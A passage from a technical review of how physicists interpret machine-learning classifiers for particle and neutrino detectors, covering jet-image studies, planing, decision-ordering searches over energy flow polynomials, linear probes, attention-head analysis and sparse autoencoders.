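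UC Irvine's *AI takes on one of physics’ biggest mysteries* presents these explanations as a major advantage and quotes Jianming Bian, one of the researchers, as saying that the work is "about understanding why". In the paper, Sagar and colleagues are more cautious. They say that the model writes its reasons after the fact and that experts haven't yet checked them, and they don't claim that the reasons reflect how the model reached the label. When they removed the descriptions of each event type from the model's instructions, its accuracy was still 0.86 and its explanations were much the same. They take this as a sign that the model can use knowledge from its earlier training to write plausible physics, not as evidence that it understands the physics.

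A written reason has an advantage over a saliency map because it names a feature that masking can test, such as "a long muon track." A researcher could remove the track from the image and, for comparison, remove the same amount of charge from a part the explanation doesn't mention. If the reason is accurate, removing the track should lower the muon-neutrino score much more than the comparison edit does, and the new explanation should no longer mention the track. If the explanation changes but the score doesn't, the model can describe the image but doesn't base its label on what it describes. If the score falls but the new explanation still mentions a long track, the explanation is wrong about the image.

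In their evaluation, Sagar and colleagues made the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase followed immediately by a label. A researcher could also test the model by forcing it to begin with the wrong label and then asking for a reason. If the model is given the electron-neutrino label for a clear muon event and then describes a shower that isn't there, its reasons depend more on the label than on the image.

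## Reproducing the network's decisions with known observables

Masking tests one feature at a time, and the researcher has to know which feature to remove. Another approach is to train a small classifier on a few known observables and check whether it sorts particles the same way as the network. If it does, physicists can describe the network's behaviour in terms of those observables. If the small classifier does worse, the image probably contains information that the observables miss, since they are all calculated from the image. Most of this work is on jets, for which physicists have many well-understood observables to try.

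### Jet images

A jet image shows the energy in each calorimeter cell as the brightness of a pixel. In *Jet-Images*, de Oliveira, Kagan and colleagues (2015) trained networks on 8 million of these images to separate W jets from ordinary quark and gluon jets. They used only jets with masses between 65 and 95 GeV, close to the W's mass, to concentrate on the shape of the jets. The networks did better than any two of three standard observables combined: the jet mass, $\tau_{21}$ (which is low for jets with two cores) and the distance between the two cores.

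De Oliveira and colleagues tested which of the three observables the networks had learned by combining each network's output with one observable at a time. If the combination separates the jets better than the network alone, the network has not captured all the useful information in that observable. Adding $\tau_{21}$ or the distance between cores made no difference, but adding the mass improved the separation. They concluded that the networks had fully learned the first two observables but not the mass.

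The test can wrongly indicate that a network has learned a quantity, as they note in a footnote. Suppose the label is the product of two quantities, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. Neither quantity alone carries any information about the label, so adding one of them to a network that ignores both brings no improvement, and the test would count that quantity as learned.

Other early diagnostics looked for patterns in the network's output. Kasieczka, Plehn and colleagues (2017), in *Deep-learning Top Taggers or The End of QCD?*, calculated how strongly each pixel $x_{ij}$ correlates with the output $y$ over many images:

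$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum (x_{ij}-\bar x_{ij})(y-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_{ij}-\bar x_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (y-\bar y)^2}}$$

Like any covariance map, this one can highlight pixels that the network does not use. *Image-Based Jet Analysis* (2020) describes another technique, which is to run a large set of images through the network and average those that most strongly activate one neuron. The average gives a picture of what the neuron responds to, though it may not be recognisable. In the last layers of their own network, Kasieczka and colleagues found neurons that responded quite differently to top-quark jets and ordinary jets, but could not link these neurons to any pattern in the image.

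A third diagnostic is to plot an observable against the network's output. In *Jet Constituents for Deep Neural Network Based Top Quark Tagging* (2017), ordinary jets got a top-like score only if their mass was within about 30 GeV of the top quark's, and the paper takes this as a sign that the network had learned the mass. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because top jets are much heavier than most ordinary jets and almost any accurate classifier would give heavy jets higher scores. The upper edge of the mass window is stronger evidence, because a network that simply gave high scores to wide jets with several cores would probably not reject jets for being too heavy.

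*Jet Substructure Classification in High-Energy Physics with Deep Neural Networks* (Baldi, Bauer and colleagues, 2016) compared a network trained on images with boosted decision trees trained on six standard observables. The network's AUC was 0.953 and the trees' was 0.950. When the researchers added an average of 50 unrelated collisions to each event, as happens at the Large Hadron Collider, the AUCs fell to 0.940 and 0.932. The researchers suggest that the gap widened because the observables come from idealised arguments that leave out these extra collisions.

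Baldi and colleagues then asked whether the network had learned a new strategy or had rediscovered and refined the old one. They set both classifiers to reject the same share of ordinary jets and plotted the six observables for the jets each one accepted. Both mostly accepted jets with values typical of a W, though the network sometimes kept slightly more with untypical values. The researchers think the network found the same region as the trees and then improved on it. That is plausible, but plots of one observable at a time can't show whether two classifiers agree about individual jets.

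### Planing away an observable

Instead of asking whether an observable correlates with the output, one can make the observable useless and see what the network can still do. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, developed this into the method called planing, which Boge and de Regt use as evidence that networks acquire concepts. Each event gets a weight

$$w_i=\frac{1}{C\,p(m_i)},$$

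where $p(m)$ is the distribution of the observable $m$ within the event's own class and $C$ is a constant. If 40% of signal events and 2% of background events fall in a certain mass bin, each background event there gets 20 times the weight of a signal event. The weighted histograms of both classes are then flat, and the mass no longer separates them.

Chang and colleagues simulated a heavy particle, the Z′, that decays into an electron and a positron, against a background of such pairs produced by a photon. The networks received only the energies and momenta of the electron and positron. In one version of the model, theory implies that mass is the only difference between signal and background. A deep network reached an AUC of 0.989. A new network trained on planed events, which were reweighted so that mass no longer separated signal from background, reached 0.494, no better than guessing.

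In another version, the Z′ interacts only with left-handed particles, and planing the mass left enough information for even a linear classifier to reach an AUC of 0.627. The classifier's output had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between how closely the electron and the positron follow the beam. Planing this difference together with the mass reduced the AUC to between 0.52 and 0.53. The two observables therefore account for nearly all the separation. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the remainder is physics or noise from binning the histograms.

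Planing in this form involves retraining, so it measures the information in the data rather than how the original network used the mass. De Oliveira and colleagues had also run their original networks, without retraining, on jets reweighted in mass, $\tau_{21}$ and transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam). As a check, they used unweighted jets from a narrow window of mass (79 to 81 GeV) and $\tau_{21}$ (0.19 to 0.21). A network that still separates these jets must be using something other than mass and $\tau_{21}$.

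According to *Investigating the Quantum Properties of Jets* (2016), part of that something else is colour flow. Colour is the strong force's version of electric charge. A W has none, so the two quarks from its decay are colour-connected to each other and tend to radiate into the space between them. Ordinary jets do this less. An existing observable, the jet pull angle, measures this tendency, but it was not enough to explain the networks' remaining performance. By 2016, physicists could name much, but not all, of what these networks had learned.

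### Comparing decisions pair by pair

Planing requires a researcher to guess the right observable. Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson automated the search in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (2021). They needed to measure whether two classifiers make the same decisions, which comparing AUCs doesn't show.

Their measure takes one signal jet $x$ and one background jet $x'$ and checks whether classifiers $f$ and $g$ rank them in the same order. The decision ordering is

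$$\mathrm{DO}[f,g](x,x')=\Theta\Big(\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)\big(g(x)-g(x')\big)\Big),$$

where $\Theta$ is 1 if its argument is zero or positive and 0 if it is negative. The average decision ordering, or ADO, is the mean of this over all signal–background pairs. It equals 1 if the classifiers agree on every pair and 0.5 if their rankings are unrelated. An ADO below 0.5 counts as its mirror image above 0.5, because reversing a classifier's scale makes no real difference. AUC has the same structure, except that it compares a classifier's ranking with the true labels instead of with another classifier's ranking.

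The table gives an example with three W jets and two ordinary jets, which form six pairs.

| Jet | True type | Network | Current observables | Candidate P | Candidate Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | W | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11 | 6 |
| B | W | 0.7 | 0.5 | 12 | 7 |
| C | W | 0.4 | 0.7 | 5 | 9 |
| D | Ordinary | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8 | 4 |
| E | Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 | 5 |

The network orders five of the six pairs correctly but wrongly ranks C below D. The classifier built from the current observables also orders five correctly, but it wrongly ranks B below D. Both have an AUC of 5/6, or 0.83. They agree on only four pairs, so the ADO is 4/6, or 0.67.

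The next round uses only the two disputed pairs, B–D and C–D. Candidate P ranks B above D and C below D, as the network does, so its ADO on these pairs is 1. Candidate Q agrees with the network only on B–D, so its ADO is 0.5. The method selects P, even though Q ranks both pairs correctly, because the aim is to copy the network, including its mistakes.

The full procedure is:

1. Train a network on the images and leave it fixed from then on.
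2. Train a small network on the current observables.
3. Collect the signal–background pairs that the two networks rank differently.
4. For every candidate observable in a large library, calculate the ADO with the image network on those pairs alone.
5. Add the candidate with the highest ADO to the current observables, and repeat from step 2 until the ADO over all pairs stops improving.

### Energy flow polynomials

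The library consists of energy flow polynomials, a family of observables built from two ingredients: the share $z_a$ of the jet's transverse momentum in cell $a$, and the angular distance $\theta_{ab}$ between cells $a$ and $b$. One of the simplest is

$$\sum_a\sum_b z_a z_b\,\theta_{ab}^2 .$$

For the W jet described earlier, with two equal cores 0.32 radians apart, the sum is $2\times\tfrac14\times 0.32^2\approx0.051$. For narrow jets, the sum is about twice the squared ratio of mass to transverse momentum. More complex polynomials sum over groups of three, four or more cells and multiply different combinations of the distances between them. Physicists draw each polynomial as a graph, with a dot for every cell in the group and a line for every distance in the product.

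Faucett and colleagues also raised each momentum share to a power $\kappa$ and each distance to a power $\beta$, and varied both exponents. With $\kappa=2$, high-momentum cells dominate the sum. With $\kappa=0$, every lit cell has equal weight, and the polynomial with a single dot equals the number of lit cells. Only $\kappa=1$ gives observables that are infrared and collinear safe. After the researchers removed duplicates, the library had 7,545 observables.

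### Closing the gap for W jets

Faucett and colleagues used a convolutional network and 5 million simulated jets to repeat the comparison by Baldi and colleagues. A small network using the six standard observables had an AUC of 0.9504, and the convolutional network had 0.9531. The difference is small but about nine times its statistical uncertainty. The two networks agreed on 97.1% of pairs.

The search among the disputed pairs chose

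$$\sum_{a,b,c,d} z_a^2z_b^2z_c^2z_d^2\,\sqrt{\theta_{ab}\theta_{bc}\theta_{ac}\theta_{ad}} .$$

This sum is zero unless the jet has energy in at least three directions, so it measures how far a jet departs from having only two cores. Squaring the momenta gives more weight to the most energetic cells. Adding this one observable raised the small network's AUC to 0.9528, which matches the image network within the uncertainties. No one had used an observable of this kind to identify W jets before.

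The seventh observable closed the gap in accuracy, but the overall ADO stayed at 0.971, so the decisions were not noticeably closer to the image network's. Faucett and colleagues take the remaining disagreement as a sign that the seven observables miss some information. Some of it may only be random variation in training, since two copies of the same network trained from different starting weights would also disagree on some pairs. Measuring the ADO between such copies would show how much disagreement to expect. Their results for a network trained on 488 observables give a hint, because its ADO with the image network was only 0.978 even though it was slightly more accurate.

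An ADO of 0.971 also sounds more impressive than it is. Two classifiers disagree about a pair only when exactly one of them is wrong, so

$$1-\mathrm{ADO}=e_f+e_g-2e_{fg},$$

where $e_f$ and $e_g$ are the shares of pairs each classifier gets wrong (1 minus its AUC) and $e_{fg}$ is the share both get wrong. With errors of about 5% each, the ADO would be about 0.91 even if their mistakes were unrelated. The measured value implies that the small network repeats about 70% of the image network's mistakes. That is real similarity, though some of it is inevitable because certain W jets look like ordinary jets to any classifier.

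The researchers then restarted the search from only the jet's mass and transverse momentum, which gave an AUC of 0.912. Seven rounds raised the AUC to 0.9528, with an ADO of 0.974. The first polynomial chosen responds to energetic particles close together, the second responds to low-energy radiation at wide angles, and the third counts the cells that registered energy. The search reached the same accuracy even though its library contained none of the standard ratios that theorists had designed for identifying W jets.

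A search guided by the true labels did worse, with an AUC that never rose above 0.951. Each round kept the pairs that the current observables ranked incorrectly and looked for an observable that corrected them. But even the best possible classifier gets some pairs wrong, because some W jets look more like ordinary jets than some ordinary jets do. These pairs stay in the sample every round and increasingly determine which observable is chosen. When the search is guided by the network instead, it only has to match the network's ranking of these pairs, which is possible because that ranking is a function of the image. A brute-force search, which trained a new classifier for every candidate, needed one polynomial fewer but far more computing time, even with a library of only 486 candidates.

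Equally accurate classifiers can also differ more in their decisions than they do for W jets. *Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets* (Faucett, Hsu and Whiteson, 2022) studies hypothetical jets in which some of the particles are dark matter and leave no trace in the detector. In two of the six simulated cases, decision trees using 15 observables were as accurate as a network using the individual particles, with AUCs of about 0.81 and 0.75. The ADOs were only 0.844 and 0.805, and the paper concludes that the trees and the network used distinct strategies. By the formula above, the trees repeated about 60% of the network's mistakes, compared with 70% for W jets, so the difference from W jets is smaller than the ADOs suggest. In the four cases with a gap in accuracy, the guided search found one polynomial that improved both the AUC and the ADO. The missing information came mainly from particles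 with low momentum, whose simulation is among the less reliable parts of jet physics.

### Electrons in a calorimeter

The same method works for single particles. *Learning to Identify Electrons* (Collado, Howard and colleagues, 2021) applied it to distinguishing electrons from jets that resemble them in a simulated collider detector. The network received two images of each candidate, one from the electromagnetic calorimeter (31 by 31 cells) and a coarser one from the hadronic calorimeter behind it. The comparison classifier received seven features that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider commonly use, including the width of the shower, the ratio of hadronic to electromagnetic energy, and the amount of energy around the candidate.

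The classifier using the seven features reached an AUC of 0.945, and the network using the images reached 0.972. Collado and colleagues describe the gap as about 5%, without defining the percentage. If both classifiers keep half of the electrons, the one using the seven features accepts one jet in 33 and the network accepts one in 94. Giving the network the seven features as well as the images barely improved it, which suggests that it had already extracted the useful information in those features from the images.

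The guided search found two simple observables, both calculated from the electromagnetic image:

$$\sum_{a,b} z_az_b\,\theta_{ab}^{1/2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_a z_a^2 .$$

The first observable measures how widely the energy spreads. The second is large when a few cells hold most of the energy, as they do for an electron. Adding either one to the seven features raised the AUC to 0.970, and further searching gave no significant improvement. The new observables help because they also use the structure of the jets that imitate electrons, whereas experts had designed the standard features around an electron's compact shower.

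Adding just the candidate's mass and transverse momentum to the seven features raised the AUC to 0.965, closing about three-quarters of the gap to the network's. Transverse momentum can't separate the classes by itself, because Collado and colleagues had weighted the jets to match the electrons in transverse momentum. It probably helps by setting a scale for the other features, since the same amount of surrounding energy matters more for a low-momentum candidate than for a high-momentum one. Much of the network's advantage may therefore have come from using familiar quantities well.

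The size of the gap also depends on the simulation. Collado and colleagues used a fast, simplified simulation that models only one layer of each calorimeter and does not accurately describe the photons that electrons radiate. They expect the numbers to change in a realistic detector and recommend testing the two observables there. They compare the final sets of observables with the network by AUC, not by overall ADO, so the result is better evidence that the observables match the network's accuracy than that they reproduce its decisions.

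### A formula for quark and gluon jets

In *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (December 2025), Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn tried to go from a list of observables to a formula. They studied ParticleNet-Lite, a small version of ParticleNet, trained to separate jets started by quarks from jets started by gluons. Gluons carry more colour charge and radiate more, so their jets contain more particles and are usually wider.

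ParticleNet-Lite summarises each jet in 64 numbers before it makes a decision. Vent and colleagues looked for the directions in this 64-dimensional space along which jets vary most, a technique called principal component analysis. A classifier using only the first five directions had an AUC of 0.902, almost the same as the full network's 0.903. They then looked for observables that matched the directions:

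- The first had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of particles in the jet. Adding a measure of how varied the particle types are raised this to 0.96.
- The second had a correlation of 0.84 with the jet's width, after they removed the part of the width that depends on the number of particles.
- The third had a correlation of up to 0.68 with measures of how evenly the particles share the jet's momentum.
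- The fourth matched no single observable, and the fifth had a correlation of only 0.23 with the fraction of energy in charged particles.

The first match is convincing. The third is less so, because Vent and colleagues found it by trying various combinations, and a correlation of 0.68 accounts for less than half of the variance. A classifier trained on seven observables chosen to represent the five directions had an AUC of 0.884, compared with 0.902 for the directions themselves. Replacing the directions with named observables therefore lost some of the information the network had extracted.

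To get a formula, they trained a small network on the seven observables and ran a symbolic regression on its output. The best compromise between accuracy and simplicity was

$$P(\text{quark})\approx 0.061+0.89\tanh^3\!\left[\frac{0.56}{n}-0.008\,S\,r+\frac{0.008\,C^2}{D^2\,(C-0.29)^2}\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of particles divided by 100, $S$ measures the variety of particle types, $r$ describes how momentum spreads out from the jet's axis, $C$ combines the momenta of pairs of particles with the distances between them, and $D$ is large when a few particles carry most of the momentum. The main effect comes from the term $0.56/n$. With the other two terms in the brackets set to zero, a jet of 30 particles gets a quark probability of 0.83 and a jet of 80 particles gets 0.26.

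The formula's AUC is 0.874, the same as that of the small network it imitates. ParticleNet-Lite, a different network, has an AUC of 0.903. At a setting that keeps 30% of quark jets, the formula accepts one gluon jet in 68 and ParticleNet-Lite accepts one in 95. About a third of the difference in AUC comes from how the researchers scaled the inputs for the regression, since a network with the same seven observables and standard scaling reached 0.884. The rest comes from information that the seven observables lack.

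That information may be of little use. Vent and colleagues trained all their models on jets simulated with the program Pythia, then tested them on jets from Herwig, which models the formation of particles from quarks and gluons differently. The formula's AUC fell to 0.801 and ParticleNet-Lite's fell to 0.804. The gap between them was 0.029 on Pythia jets but only 0.003 on Herwig jets, so most of ParticleNet-Lite's advantage seems to have come from details peculiar to Pythia. Faucett and colleagues had warned that a network may outperform known observables by using unintended artifacts of the simulation.

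### Equal decisions from different computations

Even if a set of observables reproduced a network's decisions perfectly, that would not show that the network computes them. For example, when tested as a seventh observable for W jets, the number of lit cells ranked third and gave an AUC of 0.9525, almost as high as the top-ranked candidate. But a convolutional network's output changes continuously with the energy in each cell, so adding a trace of energy to an empty cell hardly affects the output but raises the count by one. Faucett and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch of this kind and treat the observables as a compact way of matching the network's decisions, not as a copy of its internal steps.

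The researchers point out that physicists need to check that a classifier relies on real physics and to estimate its errors, and that seven observables are far easier to calibrate than 1,024 pixels. Physicists can even use the small classifier in place of the network, and then they no longer need to know how the network works. This seems right for practical purposes, but it changes the claim from "the network has learned these observables" to "these observables are enough to do what the network does".

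The agreement also holds only for the sample used to measure it, so measuring the ADO again on a deliberately altered sample would be a stricter test. Vent and colleagues ran a partial version of this test on Herwig jets, but they compared AUCs, which could stay close even if the individual decisions agreed less.

### Observables that stand in for one another

Correlated observables can often replace each other, so the search may not identify a unique one. For W jets, the top-scoring polynomial had an ADO of 0.6207 on the disputed pairs and the number of lit cells had 0.6205, a negligible difference. The two observables are physically quite different. Faucett and colleagues suggest that the polynomial describes the W jets more sharply and the count describes the background more sharply, but that both happen to improve the decisions in a similar way. In the electron study, either of two observables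 closed most of the gap. Vent and colleagues ran their regression five times at the same level of complexity and got five different formulas, each with an AUC of 0.874.

Correlations between observables also distort attempts to rank them. Vent and colleagues calculated Shapley values for several small classifiers. Quarks typically produce narrow jets, yet in one classifier a small width appeared to count as evidence for a gluon. They attribute this to the standard method of filling in missing observables, which treats width and number of particles as independent although they rise together. The apparent effect of $C$ on the decision also reversed direction when they changed the other inputs. With three nearly uncorrelated observables, the Shapley values matched physical expectations.

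One answer is to accept a family of equivalent observables instead of choosing one, since the family can still be informative. For W jets, most of the top ten observables were polynomials with $\kappa=2$ that require at least three directions, and the best infrared and collinear safe observable ranked 5,531st. When the choice within a family matters, researchers can look for cases where its members disagree, as in the earlier test that separates the photon gap from shower depth. They could also erase one observable from the network's internal signals and see whether the decisions change.

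### What is missing from the library

A search can find only the observables in its library. If Faucett and colleagues had included only infrared and collinear safe polynomials, the best addition would have raised the AUC from 0.9504 to just 0.9507, and they might have concluded that the network had found something beyond any simple observable. The mix of candidates also matters. Their library had four times as many unsafe observables as safe ones, and they concede that this may partly explain why unsafe ones were selected so early.

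The search also adds one observable at a time, so it can miss two that are useful only in combination, like the two quantities in de Oliveira and colleagues' footnote. Faucett and colleagues accept this because they want observables that are each informative on their own. The search would find a ratio of two polynomials only if someone had put that ratio in the library beforehand.

The network trained on 488 observables matched the image network without a guided search, but a classifier with 488 inputs is hardly easier to understand than one with 1,024 pixels. A match is informative when the list of observables is short. If no short list works, either the library lacks the right observable or the image network's strategy has no simple description, and the search can't show which.

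For electrons and photons in neutrino detectors, the obvious candidates are the gap length, the dE/dx of the trunk, and the depth and width of the shower. The library should also include physically uninteresting quantities, such as the number of lit pixels, the total charge and the distance to the edge of the image. Without the pixel count, a search could select the photon gap as the best available description of the earlier pixel counter, even though the counter never used the gap.

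## What the network stores and what it uses

A few observables can reproduce a network's decisions even if the network computes none of them, so several research groups have examined the activations directly. They test which known quantities can be read from the activations, and whether removing or overwriting those quantities changes the output. A network often stores quantities that barely affect its output.

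### Clusters of activations

The simplest approach is to map the activations and look for clusters. *Revealing Fundamental Physics from the Daya Bay Neutrino Experiment* (Racah, Ko and colleagues, 2016) did this with real events from detectors near nuclear reactors in China. An antineutrino there usually produces two flashes of light, a prompt one from a positron and a delayed one from a neutron. Each flash gives an image of 8 by 24 pixels, with one pixel for each light sensor. One network learned to sort labelled images into five classes. Another, an autoencoder, learned without labels to compress each image into 10 numbers and reconstruct the image from them. The researchers then mapped the activations with t-SNE, which arranges points in two dimensions so that neighbours in activation space stay neighbours.

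Both maps had clusters that matched event types. Muons formed the clearest cluster in the autoencoder's map, but this is weak evidence of learning because muons deposit far more charge than some other events. A method that labels each event like its most similar neighbours scored 0.996 for muons, and the trained network scored 0.997 (1 means no missed muons and no false ones). Other clusters mixed prompt and delayed flashes, and Racah and colleagues found that the images in them had almost the same charge pattern. Physicists separate such flashes by timing, which the network wasn't given. The clusters therefore followed the charge pattern, which only sometimes matches the event type.

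Young and Terao (2025), in *Panda*, mapped the internal features of a network trained on simulated liquid-argon images without particle labels. During training, one copy of the network receives a cropped or partly hidden image and is trained to group its points the same way as a second copy that receives more of the image. Most particle types separated on the map, but electrons overlapped with photons and muons with pions. Young and Terao attribute the overlap to known ambiguities, such as photon showers with no visible gap. Colouring the photons by conversion distance would test this explanation. If it is correct, photons that convert within 2 cm should lie among the electrons, and those that convert after 20 cm should not.

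Young and colleagues measured how much of one result from the later Panda V2 came from training. They used simulated events from NEXT, a chamber of xenon gas in which freed electrons drift up to 3.6 m. The charge spreads out as it drifts, so tracks farther from the readout look thicker. A linear model recovered the drift distance from the trained network's activations with a typical error of 4.9 cm, although the network had never received absolute positions. The error was 19.9 cm with an untrained network and 104 cm with the raw input. An error of 104 cm is no better than always guessing the middle, because positions spread evenly over 360 cm have a standard deviation of $360/\sqrt{12}\approx 104$ cm. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore came from the architecture with random weights, and training reduced the remaining error by a factor of about four.

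### Linear probes

The model that recovered the drift distance is a linear probe, a weighted sum $w\cdot h+b$ of the activations $h$ that a researcher fits on one set of events and tests on another. If the probe predicts $\hat y$ for a quantity whose true value is $y$, the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than the average $\bar y$.

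Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. The earlier trunk classifier, for example, stores the gap length but doesn't use it as evidence. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may store the quantity in a non-linear form.

Some quantities are easy to read from almost any network. For a narrow jet with transverse momentum $p_T$,

$$m^2\approx p_T\sum_i p_{T,i}\,\Delta R_i^2,$$

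where $p_{T,i}$ is the transverse momentum of particle $i$ and $\Delta R_i$ is its angular distance from the jet's axis. The mass is thus close to a simple sum over particles. A network that processes each particle separately and then averages the results can already hold most of the information about it.

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) probed a small Particle Transformer trained to separate top-quark jets from ordinary ones. A probe for jet mass had an $R^2$ of about 0.87 before the first attention layer, when the network had not yet combined information from different particles, and 0.97 after that layer. The first value is weak evidence of what the network learned about jets, and judging the second would require running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

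### Six heads of a top-quark classifier

Rai and Ganguly also looked for the parts of the network that contribute most to identifying top jets. Each of its four attention layers runs four attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. To rank the sixteen heads, they set the output of each to zero and measured how far the log-odds of "top" fell for true top jets. The same six heads ranked highest in five networks trained from different starting weights.

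With only these six heads switched on, the AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.953, or 97.3% of its full value. That percentage makes the loss look small because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. When comparing a top jet with an ordinary jet, the network ranked them wrongly 4.7% of the time, up from 2.1%.

Rai and Ganguly then tried 200 random sets of six heads. The average AUC was 0.869, and 8 of the sets did at least as well as the chosen one, which puts it at the 96th percentile. There are 8,008 ways to choose six heads from sixteen. If 4% of them do at least as well as the chosen set, there are about 320 such sets, or roughly 140 to 620 given sampling error. So the chosen set is much better than a typical one, but it is not the only one that performs this well.

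Random sets are also rather easy to beat, because only six in sixteen include the most important head. That head alone reaches an AUC of 0.868, about the average for random sets of six. If all 8 successful sets included it, about one in nine of the random sets containing it would match the chosen set. Rai and Ganguly acknowledge that the chosen set isn't unique and value it partly for its clear interpretation. Decision ordering could show whether the successful sets also rank individual jets the same way.

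Their interpretation relies on path patching, which tests how information moves between heads. They run the network on a normal jet and on a corrupted one whose particles come from a different jet. Then they repeat the corrupted run with one head's output copied from the normal run. If $L$ is the log-odds of "top", the head's direct effect is

$$\mathrm{DE}=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{normal}}-L_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

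A score of 1 means that this one head restores the normal result. The most important head, in the first layer, scored 4.25, and Rai and Ganguly call it the primary source. They call three heads in the next layer, which had negative scores, "relays", and one head in the last layer, which scored 0.71, the "readout".

These scores are hard to trust because their denominator is so small. It is the difference between the average $L$ for normal jets (0.021) and for corrupted ones (0.089), which is only 0.068, whereas top jets and ordinary jets differ by about 6. The score of 4.25 therefore represents a shift of about 0.29 towards "ordinary", far past the normal value. The signs of the scores stayed the same with a second kind of corruption, which is reassuring, but the scores are still weak evidence for assigning roles.

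The claim that some heads are redundant is also doubtful. Rai and Ganguly base it on pairs of heads whose joint removal does less damage than the sum of the separate removals. But if one head could stand in for another, removing either alone should do little damage, and removing both should do much more. Removing the most important head lowered the log-odds by about 1.5, while removing it together with its closest partner lowered them by only 0.73. The two outputs seem to partly offset each other, so removing one leaves the other uncorrected.

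In a more convincing test, they fed the activations from the last of the four attention layers straight into the network's final classification layer, a technique called the logit lens, and got an AUC of 0.111. A newly trained linear probe on the same activations got 0.977. The activations contained the information, but in a form the final layer could not yet use correctly, and the next block converted it. Anyone relying on the logit lens alone would have concluded that the network reaches its classification much later than it does.

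### Two cores or three?

A top jet usually has three dense cores, two of them from the decay of a W boson. Rai and Ganguly probed the network for energy correlators, which, like energy flow polynomials, are built from momenta and angles. Of these, $C_2$ and $D_2$ suit jets with two cores, and $N_3$ and $C_3$ suit jets with three. The two-core observables were easier to read from the network, and they suggest that it had learned the simpler task of finding the W boson inside the top jet.

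| Observable | Number of cores it targets | $R^2$ before any attention layer | Highest $R^2$ | Share of missing variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_2$ | Two | 0.670 | 0.945 | 83% |
| $D_2$ | Two | 0.639 | 0.845 | 57% |
| $N_3$ | Three | 0.374 | 0.804 | 69% |
| $C_3$ | Three | 0.303 | 0.672 | 53% |

The preference for two-core observables already exists before the attention layers. The layers then add more to the three-core observables in absolute terms, but neither group has a clear advantage in the share of missing variance gained (last column). $C_2$ and $D_2$ may score high only because they are easier functions of the input. In four of the six heads, attention between pairs of particles also distinguished top jets by three-core structure more than by two-core structure. To reconcile this with the probe results, Rai and Ganguly suggest that the heads use three-core structure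 to direct attention but don't write it into the activations.

A probe still reached an $R^2$ of 0.81 on the part of $D_2$ that jet mass doesn't predict, so the result isn't just a by-product of encoding the mass. But the probes can't show that the network classifies jets by finding the W. Testing that would require removing the two-core information from the activations and comparing the loss with that from removing three-core information.

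### Brightness and data quality in IceCube

A probe requires the researcher to name a quantity beforehand. A sparse autoencoder looks for structure without being told what to find, by rewriting the activations as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$\hat h=b+\sum_j z_j f_j.$$

Each direction $f_j$, with its strength $z_j$, is a latent. For any one event, nearly all the strengths are zero. The method uses a larger set of directions because a single activation can help represent several concepts, and the larger set may separate them. The method does not guarantee that a latent corresponds to a physical quantity.

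*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) applied this method to PolarBERT, a network that reconstructs the direction of neutrinos in IceCube, an array of light sensors in the Antarctic ice. The network condenses each simulated event into 256 numbers, which are the only input to the layers that predict the direction. The autoencoder had 1,024 latents, of which about 16 were active per event. Replacing the 256 numbers with the autoencoder's reconstruction changed the predicted direction by 0.65° on average, while replacing them with their average over events changed it by 56°.

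The researchers tested candidate latents in several steps, using separate events for finding, validating and intervening:

1. They looked for latents that separate two kinds of event and measured the AUC again on new events.
2. They matched the two kinds of event in number of pulses, total charge, number of good-quality pulses and true direction, and checked that the latent still separated them.
3. They set the latent to zero, or overwrote it with a value from the other kind of event, and compared the effect on the output with that of other latents active equally often.
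4. They repeated the analysis with three more autoencoders trained from different starting weights.

The strongest latent responds to bright, clean events. Clean events have few auxiliary pulses, which the detector didn't fully digitise because no neighbouring sensor detected light at about the same time. The latent separated bright, clean events from dim ones dominated by auxiliary pulses; its AUC was 0.91, or at worst 0.79 after matching. A similar latent appeared in all four autoencoders and passed validation in three. Another latent responds to auxiliary pulses, with an AUC of 0.84, but it passed validation in only one autoencoder. When the researchers added artificial auxiliary pulses to events, this latent's activation rose and the bright-clean latent's activation fell, as expected from their labels.

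The network unsurprisingly encodes brightness, because its first phase of training was to predict an event's total charge from the same 256 numbers. A linear probe recovered the charge with an $R^2$ of 0.997 after that phase and 0.960 after training on direction.

The direction output hardly uses these latents. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second output on the same 256 numbers to predict the size of the direction error. The table compares the effect of missing latents on the two outputs. The last column is the shift in the predicted value of $\ln(1+\text{error in degrees})$.

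| Latents removed | Change in direction error | Shift in predicted log error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean latent | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| Auxiliary latent | 0.00° | −0.06 |
| 194 latents that weaken as auxiliary pulses increase | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| 135 latents that strengthen as auxiliary pulses increase | −0.01° | −0.09 |

A shift of 0.31 multiplies one plus the predicted error by 1.36, and a shift of 0.78 multiplies it by 2.2. Both increases make sense, because an event that no longer looks clean should have a larger expected error. Removing equally active latents changed the direction error by about 0.02°, so the bright-clean latent had no special effect on it. Overwriting the latents can reveal an influence that removal misses, but it also left the direction unchanged.

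The same interventions on the same numbers clearly change the error estimate, so the null result for the first output can't be explained by interventions that were too weak to affect anything. The difference must lie in what the two outputs use. The error estimate also helps select events with accurate directions. Among the 20% of events with the smallest predicted error, the median direction error was 3.2°, compared with 20.2° for the 20% with the most charge and 51.3° for all events.

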